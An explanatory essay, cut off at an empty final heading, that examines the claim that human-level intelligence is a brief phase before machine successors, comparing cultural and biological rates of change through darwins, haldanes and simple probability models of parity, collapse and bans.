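# Is human-level intelligence a brief phase? Technological and evolutionary timescales compared

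## What is the claim, and which timescales does it compare?

The brief-phase claim is that organic, human-level intelligence lasts a very short time compared with the evolution before it and the machine intelligence after it. It comes mostly from astronomers and philosophers who write about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), the effort to detect signals or artefacts of civilisations around other stars. They mean it as a forecast about aliens as much as about people. If technological species generally give way to their own machines soon after learning to build them, then most intelligence in the universe is postbiological, meaning that it runs on machines and descends from a biological species' technology.

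The claim compares the speeds of biological and cultural evolution. In biological evolution, organisms inherit genes that vary slightly, and through natural selection the variants that help organisms reproduce become more common over many generations. A useful variant can spread only as fast as its bearers have offspring. Cultural evolution, which includes technological change, is change in the knowledge, tools and customs that people pass on by learning. A potter can learn a technique from a stranger, alter it on purpose and teach the new version the same week, so the change need not wait for a new generation. The details of how cultural evolution works are unsettled. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) based much of his argument on the speed of cultural evolution but conceded that the field had no widely accepted theory of it.

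### The argument in four premises

The best-known recent statement comes from two astrophysicists, Martin Rees and Mario Livio (2023), in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They offered it as a way of thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that an advanced civilisation could have crossed the galaxy in far less time than the galaxy has existed, yet nobody has seen any sign of one. Their argument has four premises:

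1. Civilisation is young. Human technological civilisation goes back millennia at most.
2. Organic brains have limits that machines lack. Chemistry and metabolism cap the size and processing power of a brain, perhaps not far above the human level, and those caps do not apply to electronic computers.
3. Machines overtake soon. One or two more centuries may be enough.
4. The successor persists. Inorganic intelligence might go on evolving, faster than by Darwinian selection, for billions of years.

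They conclude that organic intelligence at the human level "may be, generically, just a brief phase". The word "generically" extends the claim to other planets, but the only example is Earth, where that phase has not yet ended.

The second premise gives a reason to expect machines to end up ahead, but it would hold equally well if they took a hundred thousand years. Only the third premise concerns how soon this will happen, and for it Rees and Livio report opinions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and a few other futurists expect machine dominance in a few decades, while others expect it in centuries. Rees and Livio argue that the disagreement hardly matters, because either figure is an instant compared with the time evolution took to produce humans, and less than a millionth of the cosmic time ahead. That argument is fair for a question about aliens. Suppose a civilisation stays organic for 10,000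 years and its machines then last a billion. An astronomer who observes it at a random moment has about one chance in 100,000 of finding the organic stage, and moving the handover by a few centuries barely changes those odds.

The fourth premise affects the same calculation far more. If the machines last only 10,000 years, the odds become even, however early they took over. Rees and Livio support long persistence by observing that electronic minds would need neither liquid water nor an atmosphere, and could live in deep space. They also suggest that such minds, having evolved without natural selection, need not be aggressive and might lead quiet, contemplative lives. These points remove some obstacles to a long future but don't give a reason to expect one.

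In this argument, the organic phase ends when organic minds are no longer the most capable, even if humans survive. In an earlier version, *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015), Rees allowed that the organic ancestors of alien machines might still be living on their home planet. That version was also bolder than the essay with Livio. It measured the history of technological civilisation in centuries and said that inorganic intelligence "will then persist", while the essay with Livio has "millennia (at most)" and "might then persist".

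### Where the idea comes from

The comparison of speeds is about as old as the theory of evolution by natural selection. In 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the New Zealand newspaper The Press printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler compared the rapid development of machines, from the lever to the machinery of a great steamship, with the slow progress of animals and plants, and concluded that people were "creating our own successors". He gave no date beyond "the course of ages". Machines could not yet reproduce without human help, so he thought the two races would need each other until that changed. He expected people to live on like well-kept horses and dogs, but he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

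In *Last and First Men* (1930) and *Star Maker* (1937), the novelist Olaf Stapledon followed biology and culture over astronomical timescales, and Dick named this way of thinking "Stapledonian". In a 1966 passage that Dick quotes, Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway stated a general rule about other worlds. They held that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their control, unless it both keeps them well below its own intellectual level and regularly destroys them or wipes their memories. Few readers noticed, because Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan published a much more influential book on extraterrestrial life that same year.

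Estimates of how soon this would happen varied widely. In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay for Time, Robert Jastrow, the director of a NASA institute, argued that the human brain had not grown in 100,000 years and that its successor would probably be made of silicon. Based on the history of life, he estimated that the new species would take about a million years to evolve. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on computers instead. His book *Mind Children* (1988) predicted humanlike performance on $10,000 personal computers in forty years, or about 2028, as Moravec (1998) later recalled. Both men expected change in the same direction, but Jastrow's timescale was about 25,000 times as long as Moravec's.

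Moravec also answered Butler's point about reproduction, arguing that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and a "genetic takeover" is complete. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he ranked biological evolution as slowest and human learning as faster, and said intelligent machinery would be free of both.

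Dick applied the idea to the whole universe. He started from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying astronomical, biological and cultural factors. The last factor, L, is the lifetime of a technological civilisation. Dick argued that the oldest civilisations could be billions of years old, that L is more than 100 years and probably much more, and that cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution in the long run. He also assumed that societies improve intelligence whenever they can, which he named the Intelligence Principle. He concluded that a civilisation less than a century into its radio and computer age is still biological, one between 100 and 1,000 years into it is a mixture of organism and machine, and one beyond 1,000 years is almost certainly postbiological. On his figures, only one civilisation in a million is therefore biological.

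Later writers mostly kept the argument's structure but changed its scale and how confidently they stated it. Milan Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, added postbiological evolution as a seventh stage to the six major stages that two palaeontologists had distinguished in the history of life, from the earliest cells to technological intelligence. In the seventh stage, change comes from the deliberate accumulation of improvements instead of natural selection. The physicist Paul Davies, in *The Eerie Silence* (2010), thought the handover to machines inevitable. According to Foust's review of the book, he added that the machines might retreat into a cyberspace of their own, with no interest in the physical universe. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Alien minds* (2015), expected the most sophisticated civilisations to be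 superintelligent as well as postbiological, and asked whether they would have any conscious experience.

Butler had compared machines with the slow development of living things in the past. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) added a comparison with the time ahead, which he judged "more relevant". He called human thought a transient precursor to a machine culture that would continue for billions of years after it.

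The astronomer Michael Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, has since put a formula to a related idea. He assumes that a civilisation's technological level grows exponentially at a rate α, and that others can detect it only between a lower level K_min and an upper level K_max. The time it spends in that band is

τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max / K_min).

With a millionfold gap between the two levels, the logarithm is about 14. If technology doubles every 100 years, α is about 0.007 per year and the civilisation stays detectable for about 2,000 years. A doubling time of five years cuts that to about 100 years, and a doubling time of one year to about 20. The millionfold gap is a guess, but a much larger gap changes the result by only a factor of a few. The result depends much more on the doubling times, which are uncertain because Garrett takes the historical ones from Buckminster Fuller's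 rough estimates of how fast human knowledge doubled. The brief phase in his model is the period in which a civilisation uses technology that humans would recognise, and the civilisation itself may be old and still flourishing.

### The durations

Writers who call civilisation young date its start differently. Dick counted about 100 years for civilisation with radio and about five millennia for recorded history. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) gives technological societies about 200 years, while Garrett gives human civilisation about 100,000. The start of intelligence is no more settled. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) gives intelligent life on Earth about a million years, after four billion years of "primitive life".

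The table uses narrower stages. Its dates for hominins, *Homo sapiens*, farming, computing and Earth's habitable future are rounded textbook values, with the evidence for each beside it.

| Stage | Approximate length | Compared with 4 billion years of life | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 3.8–4 billion years | about the whole | Dick; *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* |
| Hominin lineage | 6–7 million years | 1 in 600 | oldest probable hominin fossils, from Chad |
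| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 1 in 13,000 | fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco |
| Farming | 10,000–12,000 years | 1 in 400,000 | early crops in the Near East |
| Writing | 5,000 years | 1 in 800,000 | Dick, for recorded history |
| Industry | 200 years | 1 in 20 million | *Constraining the Lifespan* |
| Electronic computing | 80 years | 1 in 50 million | first general-purpose machines, mid-1940s |
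| Earth's habitable future | 1 billion years or somewhat more | a quarter or more | models of a slowly brightening Sun |
| The Sun's remaining life | 5 billion years | longer than the whole | Dick: Sun-like stars last 10 billion years |

The standard ratio looks backwards. Ten thousand years of farming against four billion years of life is

10,000 / 4,000,000,000 = 1 / 400,000.

If the history of life filled one calendar year, farming would begin about 79 seconds before midnight on 31 December, and industry would begin a second and a half before midnight. The ratio depends heavily on which evolutionary timescale is used. "The evolutionary timescales that have produced humanity", in Rees and Livio's phrase, could also mean the history of the hominin lineage. The time since farming began is about one part in 700 of that history. It is one part in 30 of the span of *Homo sapiens*, a share few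 people would call an instant.

A second ratio looks forwards. Two centuries until machines overtake, set against a billion years in which Earth stays habitable, is

200 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 / 5,000,000.

That is well below the "millionth" in the essay. Ten thousand years is above it, at one part in 100,000 of Earth's habitable future and one in 500,000 of the Sun's remaining life. Ten thousand years of technology would be less than a millionth of the future only if that future lasted more than 10 billion years. The Sun will have died by then, so only an intelligence that had left the solar system would still exist. Rees told an interviewer, in remarks that The Marginalian (2017) reproduced, that Earth's future will last at least as long as the four billion years of evolution behind us. The planet will last that long, but its oceans will probably be gone well before then, which would matter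 to organic creatures and perhaps not to machines.

The argument also shifts from technological civilisation, which its first premise dates, to human-level intelligence, which is much older and is the subject of its conclusion. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* estimates that the intelligent stage has lasted 1/4,000 as long as the time before it. That is still brief, but it is a hundred times as long as farming has existed.

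### Four quantities in one sentence

Rees and Livio put most of their forecast into a single sentence, which can be separated into a threshold and three durations. The threshold is parity, the point at which machines match humans across nearly all intellectual work. Arrival time is the time to parity, measured from either now or the start of technological civilisation. Transition time is the time from parity to intelligence far beyond human. Persistence is how long the intelligence that follows humans lasts.

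"One or two more centuries" is an arrival time counted from now. It would be 300 to 400 years counted from the start of industry, and more than 10,000 from the start of farming. "Billions of years" is a persistence time. The essay gives no number for the transition time, from parity with humans to far above them. It describes machines that "overtake or transcend" humans, a phrase that doesn't separate those two levels, and then go on evolving faster than by Darwinian selection. Natural selection took millions of years to turn an early hominin into a human, so a transition of either one year or 50,000 years would fit that description. Garrett treats reaching parity and surpassing it as separate events. He thinks that artificial general intelligence, his term for machines that match human cognitive abilities, may exist before the end of this decade, and that the passage from there to superintelligence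 could be extremely rapid.

The quantities can vary independently. Machines might reach parity in 50 years and then need another 10,000 to get far beyond it, because some later obstacle proves harder than the earlier ones. Or they might take 1,000 years to reach parity and only a month more to get far beyond it. Either case fits the brief-phase claim if the machines then last a billion years. But machines might instead reach parity in 50 years, get far beyond it within another year, and disappear a century later, along with everyone who could rebuild them. The claim would then be false despite the early arrival and fast transition, because *Homo sapiens* would have existed for about 300,000 years longer than its successor.

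## Is technological change measurably faster than biological evolution?

The brief-phase claim assumes that culture changes faster than genes, and writers on human evolution often treat this as settled. *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?*, for instance, describes cultural mechanisms as "vastly faster" than genetic evolution. Until recently, hardly anyone had measured the difference. When the anthropologist Charles Perreault (2012) tried to measure it in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, the only existing evidence he found was anecdotal, and some of it suggested the opposite. Hunter-gatherers in northern Asia used tiny stone blades for three thousand years or more, and Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700, while the beaks of Darwin's finches in the Galápagos change measurably from one year to the next.

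### Darwins and haldanes

To compare a beak with an arrowhead, researchers need a unit that ignores what the object is and how big it is. The darwin, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane defined in 1949, is the change in the natural logarithm of a trait per million years:

rate in darwins = |ln(x₂) − ln(x₁)| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes of the trait at the start and the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Suppose the arrowheads at a site average 40 mm in one layer and 44 mm in a layer 100 years younger. The logarithm of 44/40 is about 0.095, and 100 years is 0.0001 million years, so the rate is about 950 darwins. Because of the logarithm, a 10% change counts the same in an arrowhead as in a longhouse.

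A trait that changed at one darwin for a million years would grow or shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7. At 950 darwins, the factor would be e to the power 950, which is impossible for any physical object. High values in darwins therefore describe short episodes and can't be projected forward.

The haldane measures change in standard deviations of the trait per generation. If the average beak size in a finch population shifts by half a standard deviation over five generations, the rate is 0.1 haldanes. This unit accounts for how varied the population was to begin with and how quickly it breeds. Perreault used darwins because archaeologists rarely report standard deviations and the generation length of artifacts such as arrowheads is unknown.

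### Artefacts against animals

Perreault collected 573 rates of change in artefacts from the archaeological literature, mostly on North America. They cover the length and width of stone points, the thickness of pots, the diameter of clay pipe stems, the depth of pit houses and the height of printers' type. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals, excluding laboratory populations and those that humans had disturbed. The artefact rates averaged 4,709 darwins and the animal rates 3,187. Both groups ranged from below 10 darwins to several hundred thousand, and they overlapped over most of that range.

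The averages mean little, however, because rates in both groups fall as the measuring interval gets longer. Biologists had known this about animals since the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich documented it in 1983. The simplest example is a trait that increases and then decreases again. If a drought makes the average beak 4% larger in one year, the rate for that year is about 39,000 darwins. If beaks then fluctuate for a century and end up 4% larger than they began, the rate for the century is about 390 darwins, even though the birds never changed more slowly. Comparing a decade of technology with a million years of fossils will therefore show an enormous difference in speed, much of it due to the choice of intervals.

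To remove this effect, Perreault plotted the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval, fitted a straight line to each group, and compared the lines at the same interval.

| Interval | Artefacts | Animals | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 month | 76,104 darwins (1% change) | 76,104 darwins (1% change) | 1 |
| 1 year | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) | 14,707 darwins (about 1.5%) | 1.5 |
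| 1,000 years | 349 darwins (42%) | 61 darwins (6%) | 5.7 |

Artefacts change faster than animals, and the gap widens over longer periods. But even over 1,000 years, artefacts change less than six times as fast. If Perreault had compared artefacts over one year with animals over 1,000 years, artefacts would have appeared to change about 360 times as fast.

The dependence on intervals can also make culture seem to be speeding up. Archaeologists can date recent objects more finely than old ones, so recent rates tend to come from shorter intervals and look faster. On Perreault's fitted line, artefacts ten times as old appear to change at a little over half the rate. He concluded that this could account for much of the apparent acceleration in the archaeological record, and the same doubt applies to plots of accelerating milestones in history. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic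 Process* (2016) raises a separate problem with measuring cultural change per year. Mutations arrive at a roughly constant rate per year, but cultural change probably depends on how often people interact, and there are far more people now than in the Stone Age. If researchers counted time in interactions, a modern year would be much longer than a Neolithic one and the acceleration might shrink, but nobody has found a practical way to do the conversion.

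### How "six times faster" becomes an instant

A ratio below six can be reconciled with Rees and Livio's picture of technology as an instant beside evolutionary time. The ratio compares how much change happens in the same time, while "an instant" refers to how long the same change takes. The two comparisons can give very different numbers when change builds up slowly.

Perreault's fitted slopes are −0.599 for artefacts and −0.793 for animals. Multiplying a rate by the elapsed time gives the accumulated change, which adds 1 to each slope. Accumulated change, measured in logarithms, therefore grows as time to the power 0.40 for artefacts and 0.21 for animals. Over 1,000 years artefacts accumulate 0.349 and animals 0.061, a ratio of about 5.7. For animals to accumulate as much as artefacts do in 1,000 years, they need

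1,000 × 5.7^(1/0.207) ≈ 1,000 × 4,600 = 4.6 million years.

A typical animal trait would need roughly 5 million years to change by 42%, which a typical artefact does in 1,000 years. Perreault did not report this figure, which is calculated from his lines. A modest advantage in rate can produce an enormous difference in waiting time because, when change grows only as the 0.21 power of time, doubling the amount of change takes about 28 times as long.

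The figure of 5 million years is very uncertain because it depends on a small exponent that the data barely pin down. Changing the difference between the two slopes by one standard error in either direction, while keeping the 1,000-year values fixed, gives a range of 1 million to almost 50 million years. Perreault also fitted the lines without fossils, which lowers the exponent for animals to about 0.12 and raises the figure to about 25 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. If the comparison instead starts from the 6% that animals change in 1,000 years, artefacts need about 13 years to change as much, which makes them about 80 times as fast rather than 4,600 times.

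Biology also gives a reason to distrust a straight line that runs to 5 million years. *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts* presents evidence from several large datasets that vertebrate traits stay within bounds for up to about a million years, while species follow a local optimum that moves. After that, rare but substantial shifts make lineages diverge. If so, animals catch up sooner than a line fitted mostly to shorter intervals predicts.

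### Noise, stasis and drift

Perreault gave two explanations for why rates fall with longer intervals: reversals average out, and traits reach limits while time keeps running. O'Meara and Beaulieu have since argued that much of the pattern in biology may come from errors of measurement. As O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, set it out, every estimated rate contains two parts:

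estimated rate = |true change / time + error / time|

A measured rate of evolution is the sum of the true change and the measurement error, each divided by the time interval. If evolution runs at a steady pace, the first part is the same for any interval, because more time brings proportionally more change. The second part grows as the interval shrinks, because the error in measuring a jawbone, for example, stays about the same size however far apart in age the compared jawbones are. A graph of measured rates against interval length therefore shows a steep curve even if evolution never changed pace.

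They tested this by shuffling five published datasets, on subjects from body size to extinction. They separated each rate into an amount of change and a time, then reassigned the amounts to the times at random. This could pair the change in a water flea over one summer with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. They then fitted a model to the shuffled data and checked how well it predicted the real rates. In the largest dataset, 5,886 observations of body size, the model from shuffled data explained 85.6% of the variation on average, compared with 86.9% for the model fitted to the real data. For most of the curve, it hardly mattered which change went with which time. The real signal appeared mainly at long intervals, where true differences had grown large enough to outweigh the errors.

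A rough calculation shows why O'Meara and Beaulieu's point matters for Perreault's artefacts, although they did not analyse artefacts themselves. An error of 1% in the average size of a trait adds about 10,000 darwins to a rate measured over one year, but only 10 to a rate measured over 1,000 years. Perreault's typical one-year rates correspond to changes of about 1.5% and 2.2%. Archaeologists who measure a few dozen broken pots could be wrong by that much, so the one-year comparison is weak. The comparison at 1,000 years is much more reliable, because the artefacts changed by 42%.

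In *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* (2025), Stephen De Lisle and Erik Svensson came to a similar conclusion from the mathematics of ratios. On logarithmic axes, the slope of rate against time always equals the slope of accumulated change against time, minus 1. If change is unrelated to elapsed time, the rate's slope is −1. The rate's slope can be above zero only if change accelerates over time, which they think can't continue for long in nature. Their most telling example uses changes within a single generation, mostly in fish that people harvest. These changes can't be evolution from one generation to the next, yet their rates fall with time just as evolutionary rates do. De Lisle and Svensson recommend looking directly at how change accumulates.

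Their reanalysis of vertebrate body size gave a slope of −1.019, which means that differences hardly build up until the interval reaches about 72,000 years. Both noise and biology can produce such a slope. Bell (2010), in *Fluctuating selection*, explained it by natural selection that is often strong but keeps changing direction as conditions change, so that populations evolve quickly with little net change. The shuffle can't separate these explanations, because traits that wander within fixed limits also change by an amount unrelated to the elapsed time, and shuffling them would make as little difference as shuffling errors. Under either explanation, biologists can't extrapolate the rate at which finches evolve over a few decades to the deep past.

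Artefacts give a different result on this test, with a slope of −0.6. That is well short of −1, so their changes do accumulate, which errors alone could not produce. But it is also far from zero, the slope that steady progress in one direction would give. De Lisle and Svensson's simulations show that pure random drift gives a slope of −0.5, so the sizes of pots and arrowheads accumulate change at roughly the pace of a random walk. Perreault's data therefore offer little sign of sustained improvement, though they don't prove that the changes were aimless, because different processes can give the same slope, as De Lisle and Svensson warn. The average can also hide whether change was gradual or came in bursts. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution* reports that looms, programming languages and seagoing ships changed in short bursts between long quiet periods, much as the bodies of organisms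 do, while basic vocabulary changed gradually.

Perreault himself noted that he may have missed the fastest cultural changes, which would bias his results in the other direction. He used only cases that looked continuous, because when pottery at a site changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters adopted a new style or new people moved in.

### Songs, cars and moths

Old arrowheads may be a poor guide to modern culture, so Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues (2020) studied four kinds of modern product in Nature Human Behaviour. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists them: 17,094 songs from the American charts between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models from 1950 to 2010, 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890, and 170,577 clinical articles in the British Medical Journal from 1960 to 2008. The team tracked scores of traits,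 such as loud guitars, engine power and the share of a novel about the English aristocracy. For comparison, they used famous long-term studies of wild animals, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth.

The cultural products changed about as fast as the animals. Leroi explained that "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same." Producers and buyers both like moderate novelty, so a fashion that changes too much tends to reverse. The team called this cultural selection and thought it kept many traits near a slowly moving optimum, as natural selection does with beaks.

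The animals in the study were not typical, though. Biologists had chosen to study them because they hoped to see evolution within decades, and the team regarded their rates of change as close to the upper limit for organic evolution. The animals also breed about once a year. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objected that the useful comparison is with a species whose generations are as long as ours. A moth that took 20 years to reproduce would evolve far more slowly. Leroi replied that songs also have a generation time of about a year, which is how long other musicians take to hear a song, write something inspired by it and release the result, so animals that breed yearly are a fair comparison. But he agreed that even the slowest cultural products in the study change faster than human biology does.

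Perreault's comparison is the relevant one for the brief-phase claim, because the claim compares human technology with the evolution of a long-lived animal. If two populations change equally fast in haldanes but one breeds every year and the other every 20 years, the first changes 20 times as fast by the calendar. Perreault's earlier paper included a calculation of this kind, expressing every rate per generation and counting 20 years as one human generation. In his fitted lines, artefacts change roughly 35 to 40 times as fast as animals over intervals from a year to a millennium. That figure is rough, because the standard error and significance level printed for the difference in slopes can't both be right. But the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because in both, culture lets a slow-breeding species change about as fast as a moth or a finch.

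Lambert and colleagues' choice of unit may also have made culture look slow. They used haldanes, according to Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn’t evolving that quickly*, because variation is the raw material of evolution. Haldanes measure change in standard deviations, so the same shift counts for less in a more varied population, and people keep many styles in use at once. Suppose that average engine power rises from 100 to 120 horsepower while models differ by a standard deviation of 40. That is a 20% increase but only half a standard deviation. If the average beak depth of finches rises from 10 to 11 mm with a standard deviation of 1, that is a 10% increase but a full standard deviation. The engines changed more than the beaks in darwins, which measure proportional change, but less in haldanes.

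What researchers count matters as much. In *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, Schneider and Gros (2019) found a clear acceleration in album turnover. The number of albums reaching the top of the charts rose from about a dozen a year to about 40 over three decades. Most number-one albums used to take more than a month to reach the top, but now they start there. This fits with Leroi's finding, since albums can turn over faster while musical style changes slowly. In *You say you found a revolution*, a response to an earlier paper on popular music, Underwood, Long and colleagues asked whether stylistic distance between songs is what people mean by cultural change.

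### Size is not capability

The same question applies to arrowheads and pots. A longer arrowhead does not necessarily fly better, and the thickness of a pot's wall is a poor guide to how well it cooks. Darwins and haldanes measure how much a trait has changed, in any direction, while the brief-phase claim is about what machines can do. Leroi and his colleagues had no suitable data on computers or mobile phones, but he expected that computers would turn out to evolve "very fast compared with organic traits."

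The formula for the darwin works for measures of performance as well as size. The table applies it to rounded textbook figures for computing, lighting and energy. It also lists the rate that Perreault's fitted line gives for the dimensions of a typical artefact over the same interval.

| Performance measure | Improvement | Period | Rate in darwins | Typical artefact dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
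| Transistors on a chip | doubling every two years | 50 years | 347,000 | 2,100 |
| Light per unit of energy, from candle to LED | about 1,000 times | 200 years | 35,000 | 900 |
| Efficiency of heat engines, from early steam to modern gas plants | about 1% to 60% | 300 years | 14,000 | 700 |

On these figures, performance improved roughly 20 to 170 times as fast as artefact dimensions changed. The pattern over time also differs. A quantity that doubles every two years has the same rate in darwins whether measured over two years or fifty, so the slope of its rate against the measurement interval is zero. The pots and arrowheads did not show this steady, one-directional change.

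The table overstates how fast technology changes in general because it includes only celebrated successes. A spoon or a hammer would show almost no change over the same two centuries. Some of these rates can't continue. An engine that already turns 60% of its heat into work can't double its efficiency, and lighting also has a physical limit. More transistors don't translate directly into more capability, and the same problem applies to scientific output. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites a finding that scientific output doubles every nine years, or about 77,000 darwins, alongside research that found only logarithmic returns. If useful knowledge grows as the logarithm of output, each doubling adds the same amount, so exponential growth in output produces only linear growth in useful knowledge.

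Biology has no comparable record of performance. Fossils preserve the size of a hominin's skull but not which problems the hominin could solve, and even Gingerich's series of hominin brain sizes measures only volume. A full comparison of capability isn't possible because no existing scale applies to both hominins and machines.

The two kinds of measure can give very different results, as the board game Go shows. Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games that people played between 1600 and 2024 in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Openings changed faster after the internet and superhuman Go programs arrived, but the programs caused only a modest and short-lived disturbance in people's opening moves. Playing strength, however, changed abruptly. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure* recounts that its successor, AlphaZero,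 went from no knowledge of the game to superhuman play within 24 hours of practice against itself. That figure covers only the training run, not the decades of research on computers and learning methods that came before it.

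## Does an instant in evolutionary time mean soon in human time?

AlphaZero's 24 hours of training and the decades of research behind it are both instants compared with the four billion years of life on Earth. A wait of 20 years or 2,000 years for machines to match human intelligence would be an instant too. Twenty years is one part in 200 million of the history of life, and 2,000 years is one part in 2 million. If that history filled a calendar year, the two waits would last about a sixth of a second and 16 seconds. But the difference matters to people, because most of those alive today would see machines reach parity if it took 20 years, whereas after 2,000 years our own time will be as remote as the Roman Empire is now.

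Rees and Livio's argument in Scientific American doesn't depend on the date, so it holds even if AI forecasts are wrong by a very large margin. Even Jastrow's million years is 1/4,000 of the history of life and about a thousandth of the time Earth may stay habitable.

A distant outcome can also be easier to predict than a near one. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave the example of a traveller whose location an hour after setting out may be unknown, even though it may be quite certain that she will have arrived after five hours. He suggested something similar about technology in his Technological Completion Conjecture, which says that if research and development don't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom asked people who doubt that a technology will ever exist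 whether they doubt that it is feasible, or only that it will come within 50 or 200 years. Because the conjecture gives no date, it allows for a technology taking 10,000 years to arrive and doesn't help anyone plan for the next 50.

### A constant yearly chance

A simple model shows how far apart the two senses of "soon" are. Suppose that machines have not yet reached parity, and that each year has the same chance p of being the year they do. The chance that parity still hasn't come after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The median wait, by which time parity is as likely as not to have arrived, is

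median wait = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.693 / p.

If p is 0.1%, the median wait is about 693 years. A child born today who lives to 100 has a less than 10% chance of seeing parity. But the chance that machines still haven't reached it after 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000.

| Yearly chance of parity | Median wait | Chance within a century | Median wait compared with 4 billion years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
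| 3.4% | 20 years | 97% | 1 in 200 million |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 9.5% | 1 in 5.8 million |
| 0.035% | 2,000 years | 3.4% | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.00007% | 1 million years | 0.007% | 1 in 4,000 |

These chances are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one. The chances in the first and third rows differ by a factor of 100, enough to make parity within a century nearly certain in one case and unlikely in the other, but both waits are far too short to show on a chart of evolution. Even in the last row, where the chance is less than one in a million each year, the wait is short compared with the history of life.

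### A short phase with no successor

If there is also a yearly chance, q, of a collapse that no one survives, parity comes first with a probability of about p / (p + q), and the median time until either happens is about 0.693 / (p + q). If both chances are 0.1%, parity comes first only half the time, and the median length of the phase falls from 693 years to about 346.

Adding the risk of collapse therefore shortens the phase and makes a successor less likely. The length of the phase depends on the sum of the chances of collapse and succession, while whether a successor appears depends on their ratio. A short phase is no evidence that something greater will follow, because extinction would also make it short.

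Rees has been more pessimistic about survival than his essay with Livio suggests. Bostrom reports that Rees, in *Our Final Hour*, gave humanity at most a 50% chance of surviving the 21st century, while the philosopher John Leslie gave it a 30% chance of not surviving the next five centuries. Spread evenly over each period, the risks are about 0.7% and 0.07% a year. If the yearly chance of parity is 0.1%, parity comes first about 13% of the time at Rees's rate and 58% of the time at Leslie's.

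Both estimates may be too high. Bostrom suspected that scholars who consider the danger severe are more likely to write books about it. Dick thought that some part of civilisation would survive even a nuclear world war with its technology largely intact. He also cited estimates that an impact large enough to destroy civilisation happens about once every 300,000 years. If such impacts were the only danger and each one killed everybody, parity, at a 0.1% chance a year, would still come first more than 99% of the time. The ratio therefore depends almost entirely on dangers that people create.

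If a collapse left survivors, they would still have human-level intelligence and could start again. Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humans would survive but could never rebuild from. In this model, a collapse with survivors delays parity without preventing it.

### What would make the phase long

For human-level intelligence to last on an evolutionary scale, people would have to avoid both extinction and parity for hundreds of thousands of years or more. This could happen if civilisation kept collapsing and recovering forever. Bostrom thought this unlikely, since whatever caused the collapses would have to bring down every advanced civilisation without ever killing the species. Each cycle also has some chance of ending in parity or extinction instead. Unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough, the cycle eventually ends with probability one.

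Permanent stagnation could last longer because nothing need happen in it. But ordinary difficulty would only delay progress. If building a human-level machine takes a thousand hard steps and people can manage each one, they will eventually finish. Bostrom argued that progress would stop for good only if the difficulty couldn't be divided into manageable steps. An example would be an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and whose parts nobody can test separately. He doubted that such barriers would block every route out of the present human condition, and he counted biotechnology and nanotechnology as routes alongside AI. The brief-phase claim is easier to defeat on this point because it depends on machines taking over. A barrier to AI alone would prevent that, even if people went on to change their own biology.

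The other possibility is a lasting decision not to build such machines. It would need enough support to overcome the momentum of research, and it would have to bind every country and underground group for a very long time. Under the constant-chance model, a worldwide ban with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has even odds of failing within 693 years. For even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of failure would have to be about 7 in 10 million. A pause of a few months, or even a century, makes no difference on that scale.

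A ban would be much more likely to hold if it grew stronger with age. *Survival Strategies* (2008) makes the general point that anything with a fixed yearly chance of survival below 100% has no chance of lasting forever, and that it can have one only if its yearly chances improve. If the chance of parity is 0.1% a year in the first century of a ban and halves each century after that, the chance that machines ever reach parity is only about 18%.

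Bostrom saw a difficulty in enforcing such a ban. Worldwide surveillance or technologies that control people's motives might work, but they could change human life so much that it would no longer count as the human condition. He still thought a very stable political system with such powers was one way stagnation could last. This difficulty hardly matters for the brief-phase claim, because people under total surveillance would still have organic, human-level intelligence, and their phase would be long.

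### Estimating a duration from its age

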